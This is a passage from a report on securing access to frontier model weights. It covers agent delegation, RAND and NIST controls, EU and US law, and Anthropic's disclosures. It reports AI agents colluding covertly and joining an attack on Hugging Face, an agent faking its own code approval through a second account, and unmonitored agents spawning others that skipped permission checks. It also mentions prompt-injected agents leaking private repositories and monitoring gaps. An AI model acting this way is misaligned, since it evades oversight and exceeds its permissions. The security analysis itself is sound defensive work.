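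If the approver must be one of five named owners of the code, the chance falls to under 7%. The intruder has a 9.6% chance of compromising at least one owner, but that includes a 3.0% chance that the owner's account is the only one they get. These figures assume that break-ins are independent and that an honest reviewer would spot a malicious change. The second assumption is optimistic if the change is long.

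Code review suits inference servers better than research. A researcher may change an experiment ten times in a day, and waiting for a colleague to review each change would be frustrating. One compromise is to let unreviewed code run only on smaller or older models and require review for any job that reads a frontier checkpoint. Even reviewed research code has the weights in memory while it runs, so the cluster still needs limits on outgoing data.

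### One job, one checkpoint

If each job on a cluster has its own identity, with permission to read only the checkpoint it needs, an intruder who takes over one job can read only that checkpoint. Sharing one identity across all jobs is convenient, but if fifty jobs each need a different checkpoint, an intruder who takes over any one of them can read all fifty checkpoints.

The gain is smaller if all fifty checkpoints come from the same training run, since any late one contains a usable model. Separate identities also let the company see in the log which job made each read and delete each identity when its job ends. Some jobs need many checkpoints, such as those that measure how a model changed during training. An administrator can give these jobs wider permission with an end date.

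There are too many of these identities to manage by hand, so a program creates them. Because that program can give any job access to any checkpoint, it needs the same protection as the tool that grants people access.

### Returning outputs instead of files

Many jobs don't require access to the weights file. Someone who tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests only needs its answers, so the company can offer an interface that passes prompts to an inference server and returns the output. Testers then don't need permission to read the weights, though the server still does.

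An incident at Anthropic shows the advantage. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that month, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April and obtained a key to such an interface. For roughly two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, which was then unreleased. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have taken the copy back.

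Even with an interface, someone can copy a model's abilities by training another model to imitate its outputs, a practice known as distillation. According to the same commentary, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the new model improves at high-risk tasks. It is therefore sensible to cap how much each person can collect. To prevent users from reading the weights, the interface must also refuse requests for weight values and keep users' own code off the inference server.

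Researchers who study a model's internal workings or train it further need more than its answers. An interface can run some of that work for them and return the results, but someone has to build each new function first. For unusual experiments, granting narrow access to the weights may be better.

### Agents that work under an employee's name

An AI agent is a program in which a model decides what to do next and then does it, for example by running commands or editing code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier.

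An agent running on an engineer's computer can often use the same access she has. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment*, documentation from a vendor of access software, warns that such an agent can read any credentials it can reach and act in the user's name. Suppose the engineer who releases checkpoints receives a four-hour grant to read the weights and leaves an agent running on her laptop. The agent can also read the weights during those four hours. If it copies them to the wrong place, the log will show her name, her machine and an active grant.

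*Delegated permission* avoids this by giving the agent its own identity and only part of her access:

1. The engineer obtains a grant and gives the agent a task.
2. The access system issues the agent a credential that names the agent, the engineer, the permitted actions and an end time.
3. Before each action, the system checks that the engineer's grant is still open and that the credential covers the action.
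4. The log records both names.

The agent can then never do more than the engineer could at that moment, and it can usually do much less. For a release, it needs permission only to start a fixed job that copies one checkpoint to the inference servers, so it never handles the file. If the agent misbehaves, the company can cancel its credential without locking the engineer out.

The engineer's name and the agent's name both matter to an investigator, because the engineer may have asked for the wrong thing, the agent may have made a mistake, or an attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* mentions researchers who manipulated agents on GitHub into fetching information from private code repositories and posting it in public comments. The company should therefore record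 what the agent was reading as well as what it did.

OpenAI wants a system of roughly this kind. Its job description *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* is for the head of the team whose systems protect model weights and other assets. The duties include establishing "delegated, action-scoped permissions, time-bound access, full attribution, and no credential sharing" for agents and programs. Because the description sets out work for whoever gets the job, it is good evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for but weak evidence of what it already has.

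Most organisations don't seem to check authorisation for each action an agent takes. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports on a survey of 202 security and IT leaders, in which 34.2% said their organisations check authorisation when an agent tries to act and 21.3% said they rely on standing permissions. A security vendor commissioned the survey, and the answers may not reflect practice at frontier developers.

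### Why agents shouldn't request or approve access to weights

An agent that inherits a person's eligibility can request a grant at any time. If each of the forty researchers runs five agents, the company has 200 more potential requesters, any of which might act on instructions planted by an attacker. An agent can also write a plausible reason for its request. An approver who calls the researcher to check may hear, "That was probably my agent", and approve the request anyway.

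The person should therefore request access and then delegate part of it to the agent. The system can enforce this by requiring a physical action that an agent on the laptop can't perform, such as touching a hardware key. It should also stop an agent from passing on more access than it has. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes how one agent can give a task to a second agent, which has its own credentials, and receive results that depend on the second agent's permissions. This is another confused deputy problem, and applying the original engineer's limits to every agent in the chain prevents it.

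Permission to edit code needs the same care as permission to read weights. An agent that isn't allowed to read the weights can still get them if it can change an inference server's code and deploy the change without human review.

Approval by agents is risky because it may not be independent. Two agents that run the same model can share the same faults, and a malicious instruction in a ticket could influence both the requester and the approver. In the tests behind a July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, according to Help Net Security's summary of an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because other agents were doing it.

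An agent may also fake an approval. The UK's AI Security Institute ran tests that month on models without some of their normal safeguards, and the commentary on Anthropic's report describes an agent that used a second account it controlled to make its own code change look approved. These cases show that a second agent's approval can't safely replace a second person's, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, because both came from tests of hacking ability and neither involved a request for weights.

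Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security vendor TokenCore, argues in Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?* that only an authenticated human should approve an irreversible action. Copying weights out of storage is irreversible, so under this rule an agent could screen requests and refuse suspicious ones, but a person would have to approve the rest.

Asking an engineer to approve every step would recreate the problem of unread approvals. If a task takes an agent 200 steps, the engineer will soon click "yes" without looking. It is better to approve the task and its list of permitted actions once, and ask again only if the agent needs something outside the list.

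Agents' access also needs an end date. Help Net Security reports that Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of its customers' agents, found that 76% of the enabled ones had not run in 60 days and that 19% used keys or tokens that never expire. Some of the idle agents may run only once a quarter, but ITPro notes that an agent can also stay active after its creator changes jobs. If every delegation ends when the engineer's grant ends, a forgotten agent loses its access to the weights.

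### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a case of agents running with too much freedom, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* and the security blogger's commentary both describe. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with "very sensitive resources". Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover that employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents, which were also unmonitored and ran without the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

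Neither account identifies the sensitive resources or indicates whether they included weight storage, so the case doesn't show whether an agent could read Anthropic's weights.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what the agent did. An agent that had read a file instead of deleting jobs might have gone unnoticed.

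Anthropic said it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. According to the report, monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of Anthropic's sensitive clusters. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to "most" other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

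Outside evidence is limited. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. But the review was based only on the report, so it can't independently confirm what happened on the cluster (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

Monitoring may examine only a sample of agent activity. According to the commentary, Anthropic monitored all output in one category of agent traffic, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. For traffic outside its listed categories, the rate was 0.02%, and Anthropic applied it inconsistently. A single command can copy a whole checkpoint, and a monitor that picked 0.2% of actions at random would have a 1 in 500 chance of examining that command. The storage service therefore has to log every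 read under the agent's own identity.

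## What do security standards and laws ask for?

Most of the controls described so far appear in a published standard, but few are legally required. RAND's 2024 report gives detailed advice on securing model weights, while NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, covers computer systems in general. Laws in the European Union, California and New York apply to some developers but mostly let them choose which controls to use.

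### RAND's advice, level by level

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, to develop its five security levels. It describes the measures at each level as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer that claims to have reached security level 3 (SL3) is therefore comparing its security measures with expert advice.

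Each level adds to the one below:

| Level | Main measures on access to weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of which account reached the weights and when |
| SL2 | Weights on servers, never on laptops; keys in a KMS; frequent removal of unneeded permissions; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | A few central storage locations; caps on the number of people; no persistent access; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; manual and automated monitoring |
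| SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data; hardware protection for logs; a delay before code changes take effect; stricter vetting |
| SL5 | Isolated storage; nobody works on the system alone; no way to recover a lost key |

Some common set-ups would fail SL2. RAND advises a hardware security key check for every sensitive action, or at least for any that comes more than about 60 seconds after the last check. Microsoft's ten-minute window for activating further roles without another check would be too long.

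At SL2, researchers may still copy weights to another server, provided the company blocks or searches for copies that break its rules. At SL3, they can't make extra copies on their own.

On-request access also first appears at SL3. RAND's rule is that "no one has persistent access", and it gives periodic renewal of permissions as an example, but it doesn't say how often they must be renewed. A 90-day permission would arguably qualify, although its holder would have access for the full 90 days.

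The SL3 caps allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. If each account again has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, an intruder has a 33% chance of getting at least one of the 20 accounts that can copy weights. If copying required any two of the 20 to act together, the chance of getting enough accounts would fall to 6%. RAND does require several people to approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

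At least two people must also approve each change to sensitive code, and RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for example with a "force submit" feature. The rule is hard to reconcile with a break-glass account that lets one person change access rules in an emergency. Splitting custody of the emergency credential so that no one can use it alone would allow emergency access while still requiring two people.

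At SL3, RAND goes further than the cloud products' approval tools by restricting how even authorised users access the weights. They can read the weights freely only on a computer or network with no outside connections. Otherwise, they must use either an interface that the security team has judged hard to abuse or a server that limits how much data it sends out. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows would not meet these requirements, including those that rely on popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internal workings.

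RAND's example limits for such a server are not quite consistent. It suggests a total output below 1% of the model's size per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. But it also suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most, which adds up to 600 GB a year. RAND advises assuming that the model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size, so a thief might need only 100 GB. Leaking that much would take more than eight years through one account, but two months through all fifty. The per-account quota therefore protects well against one dishonest researcher but much less well against an intruder who controls many accounts.

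The insider-threat programme at SL3 includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. Staff also learn how to report suspicious behaviour. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, colleagues had noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. This supports the training, but in most of those cases nobody had noticed anything, and the figure leaves out thieves who were never caught.

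Monitoring becomes much stricter at SL4. Staff must be able to match all traffic in and out of the protected systems to a small set of known behaviours, and anything else raises an alert. The matching of reads to grants described earlier is similar but narrower. Changes to the code around the weights must wait at least 24 hours, which would also delay urgent repairs but prevents an intruder with several stolen accounts from proposing and approving a change overnight.

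The key policy at SL5 rules out some of the emergency measures discussed earlier. It allows no other way to request access, so a developer that loses the key also loses the weights encrypted under it. Having no other access route removes a target for attackers, but a developer would need to be very confident in the key's custodians before applying the policy to the only copy of a model.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They hotly debated limits on outgoing data, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The case for approvals and fewer permissions at SL3 is therefore stronger than the case for any particular measure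 at SL5.

A later RAND report extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Central storage helps less with these insights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

### NIST's general controls

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that organisations choose from. RAND's higher security levels draw on related standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which is written for contractors that handle sensitive government information. SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

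These are the SP 800-53 controls closest to the practices in earlier sections:

| Control | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approve, monitor and periodically review accounts, and remove those it no longer needs |
| AC-2(2), temporary and emergency accounts | Disable or remove them automatically after a set time |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Require two people to approve chosen actions |
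| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that different people should hold, and set access to match |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give people and programs only the access their tasks need |
| AC-6(7), review of privileges | Check at intervals whether people still need their privileges |
| AU-2 and AU-12, event logging | Choose which events to log, and produce the records |
| AU-6 and AU-9, audit records | Review the records and protect them from tampering |

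The controls leave many details for the organisation to decide. AC-3(2), for example, applies to "organization-defined privileged commands and/or other actions", so a developer could require two people to approve deleting a bucket but let one person download the weights from it, and still meet the control. The catalogue also allows a developer to decide under AU-2 not to log file reads.

NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. None of them includes AC-3(2), so a company can meet the high baseline without dual authorisation. NIST advises organisations that use dual authorisation to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises them to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

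NIST's AC-2(2) makes accounts expire rather than privileges, so it doesn't require on-request access. An engineer with a permanent account could hold permanent read access and still comply. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts, which are short-term and created during a crisis, from rarely used accounts of last resort. Automatic expiry doesn't apply to the latter, so a break-glass account can remain active.

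AC-5 addresses one problem from the section on logs. NIST explains that the people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. For weights, that means a bucket administrator shouldn't be able to turn off the logging of reads.

NIST has also started to adapt the catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays, which select controls and fill in their blanks for a particular use. One is for AI developers.

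### A draft standard for SL5

A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has already written an overlay for the top level. Founded in March 2025, it wants frontier developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

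Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

AC-3(2) leaves a blank for the actions that need approval from two people, and the draft emphasises those that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them. At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on weights must be a custodian with the highest clearance, so an intruder with two ordinary accounts would still lack the necessary approval. A company can enforce this with an approval workflow or by splitting a cryptographic secret between people.

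The clearances come from the Task Force's sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. These levels describe jobs, unlike RAND's, which describe how well a system protects weights. A company assigns a level to every position based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and reviews the assignments every year. An identity administrator who can't read any weights could therefore need a high clearance.

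At the higher levels, the company interviews the person and their referees, monitors them more closely and restricts their outside work. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times.

The draft is less strict than RAND about how often people are screened. Under the draft, people at SenL-5 repeat screening every 13 months, whereas RAND recommends screening every six months for anyone with access to weights from SL3 upwards. The draft's continuous monitoring may make up for part of the difference.

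In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of its employees aren't US citizens. The draft's alternative is private vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough against the most capable states and leave open whether governments would have to help. They also ask how far employers can monitor staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to work on personnel security along with hardware, software and facilities.

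The draft's rules for code that touches the weights are much stricter than most research teams would like. Systems that need direct access sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network that run only tested and signed code and where researchers can't type commands interactively. This would block several of the confused-deputy routes described earlier, but researchers would have to get even a small change to an experiment tested and signed before trying it.

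The draft has no sections on account management, separation of duties, least privilege or audit records. A developer still needs those controls, and the Task Force expects existing high-security baselines to supply most of them. A company that implemented only version 0.1 would have strong rules for approving access but no rule on when that access must end.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to show compliance. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the code, xAI had signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

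That chapter contains the code's rules on weights, and it is more specific than the Act. Signatories agree to:

- keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- manage access on those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- authorise only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multifactor authentication, and audit it at least every six months;
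- limit the number of people who can reach the weights through an interface that the company hasn't hardened against copying;
- run background checks on staff and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that manage that access.

The last rule covers identity administrators, and the register would help with backups and forgotten checkpoints. The six-month interval is weaker, because someone who joined the list just after an audit could keep unnecessary access for about 180 days, compared with 99 days under the quarterly reviews in the earlier example.

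A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Both exceptions are sensible, but the first makes it hard for outsiders to tell which controls a company uses from its signature alone.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that didn't sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice still has to satisfy the Commission that its security is adequate.

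### State laws and the duty to publish

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

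The law doesn't list the controls the framework must contain, but a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A developer that promises to review its access list every 90 days but does so only once a year has broken its framework. Another that also reviews its list once a year, but promised only "regular" reviews, probably hasn't, even though its security is the same. The law makes specific promises more useful to outsiders, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid making them. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

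SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit of weight security. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, which again leaves the choice to the company. Theft of weights is by itself a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell the state about a theft that physically harms no one.

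New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California in requiring large developers to publish their safety practices. It also requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

The table compares the instruments on five practices. "Open" means that the instrument sets no specific rule and leaves the decision to the developer.

| Instrument | Expiring access | Second approver | Emergency access | Periodic review | Access logs |
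|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels (advice) | From SL3, with no stated time limit | From SL3, for full copies and sensitive code | No bypass of code approval from SL3; no key recovery at SL5 | Frequent removal of unneeded permissions from SL2 | From SL1; nobody can edit them from SL2 |
| NIST SP 800-53 (organisations select controls) | Temporary accounts, under AC-2(2) | AC-3(2), outside all baselines | Short-term accounts expire; accounts of last resort may remain | AC-2 and AC-6(7), at an interval the organisation sets | AU-2 and AU-12, for events the organisation chooses |
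| SL5 draft 0.1 (voluntary) | Left to other baselines | Yes, including a SenL-5 custodian | Open | Job levels yearly; SenL-5 staff every 13 months | Mostly left to other baselines |
| EU code (voluntary; the Act behind it is binding) | Open | Open | Open | At least every six months | Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Open | Open | Open | Open for access lists | Open |
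| New York's RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | Open | Open | Open | Open for access lists | Open |

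## What do Anthropic and OpenAI say they do?

The laws and codes in the last section leave most decisions about access to the developers, so outsiders depend on what each developer chooses to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how their staff get access to weights. Some of the statements in these accounts are commitments, and others are goals, usually with a set date. Most describe what the company was doing when it published them, which it could stop doing without breaking a promise.

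Even a commitment may not be legally binding. California can penalise a developer that departs from the framework it publishes under SB 53. But Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it addresses legal requirements that go beyond the report in separate documents.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed two-party control, a design in which "no person has persistent access to production-critical environments". Staff would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The rule would cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Anthropic thought even small AI companies could manage this, and suggested that governments require it of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. Anthropic was recommending this to the whole industry while still implementing it internally,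 so the post isn't evidence that it had already removed persistent access.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a "non-binding" plan for its own systems. Anthropic would "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and give staff temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Each request would need a hardware device, a justification and another employee's approval. The plan also included research tools that work without direct access to weights, and fake weight files as traps. Honest employees have little reason to open a fake file, so trying to read one strongly suggests an intruder. Anthropic said many of its planned security measures were already in place but didn't mark which ones.

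Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the first of these documents to describe the whole procedure as working. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's name for the stronger protections it gives to models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. (It is a different scale from RAND's SL3.) Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must:

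1. authenticate with a physical security key;
2. give a justification;
3. get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request.

The access then ends automatically after a limited period. The second party has to respond to each request as it comes in, so an intruder can't rely on an approval the employee received weeks earlier. Anthropic expected this to reduce the chance that one compromised account would expose the weights, and to make monitoring easier because fewer accounts have access at any moment.

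Anthropic didn't say how long the "limited period" is, and its description would fit both one-hour and seven-day grants. The forty researchers in the earlier example each receive twelve grants a year. One-hour grants would give them 480 privilege-hours in total, or 0.14% of what they would hold with standing access, while seven-day grants would give them 80,640, or 23%.

The 2025 report also describes rules for changing code, which can be another way to reach the weights. In the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic required extra reviews for "some changes", a cryptographic signature on every change, and a named team to own each critical part. It used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Only one person, or perhaps only Claude, may have reviewed the changes that didn't require extra reviews. These rules are narrower than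 the 2023 proposal, which would have applied two-party control to every system involved.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data more experimental than its other new controls. Security systems can block outgoing traffic if it rises unusually. The limits don't depend on how an intruder got in, so they can still help even after someone gets past all the other controls through a stolen account, a dishonest approver or a flaw in the access tool.

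The protection depends on the speed limit and on how much the intruder can shrink the file. The table shows copying times for a model with one trillion 16-bit weights (2 TB) and for the same model shrunk to a tenth of that size, as RAND advises defenders to assume.

| Speed limit | Full 2 TB file | Reduced to 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
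| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 19 days |

The company can work out the limit it needs by dividing the size of the reduced file by the time it takes to notice a theft. The State Department noticed its email intruders after about two days. An equally quick developer would need a limit of about 9 megabits per second to stop an intruder from finishing a 200 GB copy. LastPass received its first alert 57 days after the copying began, and a developer that slow would need a limit of about 0.3 megabits per second.

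A limit that low is hard to apply to all outgoing data, because that includes the model's answers. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at roughly four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits per second of text alone. The developer therefore needs a separate route for answers, with its own limit and a way to stop anyone from sending pieces of the weights through it.

Anthropic called its controls "preliminary" in May 2025. It expected to lower the limits on outbound data over time until stealing weights unnoticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its systems. In February 2026 it claimed only that the limits made copying multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It gave no figure either time, so outsiders can't place it in the table. Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow, and this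 had the more immediate benefit of improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

### The ten controls of 2026

In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. Besides two-party control and the limits on outgoing data, four of them address weaknesses in on-request access described earlier:

- **Approved devices.** Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems containing weights. An intruder can't wait for an engineer to receive a grant and then use it from their own computer.
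- **Approved networks.** Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. A stolen token should therefore be useless on the thief's own machines. The same may be true of a signed link, if the rule covers links.
- **Approved storage.** Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. This helps with forgotten copies in less secure places, but not with extra copies inside the perimeter.
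- **Hourly sign-in.** People using privileged cloud identities have to prove who they are again every hour. By comparison, an AWS session can continue for up to 12 hours after a grant ends.

An hour is still long enough to copy the 2 TB file twice at 10 gigabits per second. An intruder who controls the engineer's approved laptop would also pass the device and network rules. The hourly sign-in might stop that intruder if it requires someone to touch a hardware key, but the engineer may touch it during normal work without suspecting anything.

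The February report is clearer than the 2025 one about who approves access. It refers to a "second employee" instead of a "second party", which rules out approval by an AI agent alone. It doesn't repeat that employees must give a justification or that access expires, but Anthropic redacted part of this entry for public safety, and the redacted text may well cover both.

The August 2026 Risk Report lists the same ten controls, according to the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic also gave two reasons why protecting weights will get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It is also tightening customer checks and making its models harder to imitate, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

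### Exceptions and redacted caveats

Anthropic acknowledges that some people or programs bypass its normal controls. In May 2025, it put "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" first on its list of further improvements. It also wanted to better measure whether staff were resolving exceptions on time. It didn't say how many exceptions or bypasses there were, or whether any affected access to weights.

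A company could truthfully report that nearly all its researchers use on-request access even if a single exception accounts for most of the exposure. Suppose 39 of the forty researchers (97.5%) use on-request access, with twelve four-hour grants each per year, and one has standing access through an exception. The 39 hold 1,872 privilege-hours a year between them, and the one holds 8,760, or 82% of the total.

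The August 2026 report contains caveats on six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted them and didn't identify the six controls. A caveat could be minor, such as an old server that still needs an upgrade, or serious, such as a team that doesn't need approval. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold these details, since they would show an attacker where to start, but without them the public can't tell which rules have exceptions or how serious those exceptions are.

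It is also unclear whether anyone at Anthropic still has persistent access. When the company defines which insiders its ASL-3 protections don't cover, it mentions people with "persistent access" to systems that process weights, though this doesn't prove that such people exist. But neither the May 2025 report nor the February 2026 list says, as the 2023 proposal did, that nobody has such access.

A failure unrelated to weight access shows that a company can also be wrong about its own controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons, according to the same commentary. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months, and its February 2026 report, written during that time, rated the related risk as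 very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that it is unusual for a safety report to correct the previous one. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. An approval rule can also fail unnoticed if the fault that disables it stops the logs.

### What Anthropic has promised to keep doing

Anthropic's main safety commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, in force when Opus 4 came out in May 2025, required ASL-3 models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic expected this to involve managing, minimizing and monitoring access to the weights. It committed to this level of protection but not to a particular method, and two-party control was one way to achieve it.

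Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. It moved away from the earlier lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid", but kept the general aim of protecting weights from most attackers. The main changes it announced in versions 3.1 and 3.2, both from April 2026, don't concern access to weights.

Anthropic's closest thing to a current promise about access is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that accompanies the policy. In a passage dated 22 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its tools and methods may change but that its protections "will be at least as rigorous as those we have in place today". It added that it couldn't guarantee how well they would work against future attackers. Under this wording, Anthropic could replace two-party control with something it judged equally rigorous, but it couldn't simply drop it to save researchers'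 time. Outsiders would struggle to notice, though, if Anthropic weakened a control whose caveats it has redacted.

### Anthropic's goals for 2027

As of 19 October 2026, the Roadmap has two security goals that could affect access to weights. In one, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027, to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights or training. Anthropic explains the goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link, but the target allows some items to remain unfinished. If the hardest items are also the ones that restrict its most powerful administrators, Anthropic could meet the target and still leave the weakest link in place.

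On 19 October, Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own data centres and running more software directly on physical machines. Running its own machines should make Anthropic less dependent on a cloud provider's staff, but it will also add administrators within Anthropic whose access the company must control.

The second goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to have central records of all critical AI development activities. Anthropic wants to use AI to search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or agents. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. If the records include every read of a weight file, they could be used to match reads to grants, as described earlier. But the goal covers "activities", so a record that a training job ran might satisfy it even without listing the files the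 job opened.

Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. It expects to have finished most of its goals by then, including the central records, but the wider list of security improvements is due up to six months later, when the weights may already be much more valuable to a thief. In May 2026, Anthropic tried to speed up this work by moving staff time to it from more experimental projects.

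Those experimental projects show how it has weighed different ways of protecting weights. In February 2026, it listed several candidates, which Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves. One was to study whether hardware-protected computing could cover the whole process of developing a model. Another was a pilot in which staff would work through interfaces instead of handling raw weights. By April it had chosen two others:

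- a small "mock" research environment with isolated networks, to find out how much extreme security would slow down its work;
- a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model.

The interface pilot would have done the most to reduce the number of people who need grants, because many jobs require only a model's answers. Anthropic may still be working on it elsewhere, since its October 2024 plan already included tools of this kind, but outsiders can no longer follow its progress through the Roadmap.

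Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock environment from 15 May to 30 September 2026, and at the time doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and run workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity, but had done little work on the corresponding physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them. It planned to move inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no date.

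The other project, which aims to detect tampering, produced a prototype that runs on live inference traffic, and Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic. The same technique might also make the limits on outgoing data more effective, because a thief who disguised pieces of the weights as answers would have to get past a check that the answers came from the model.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

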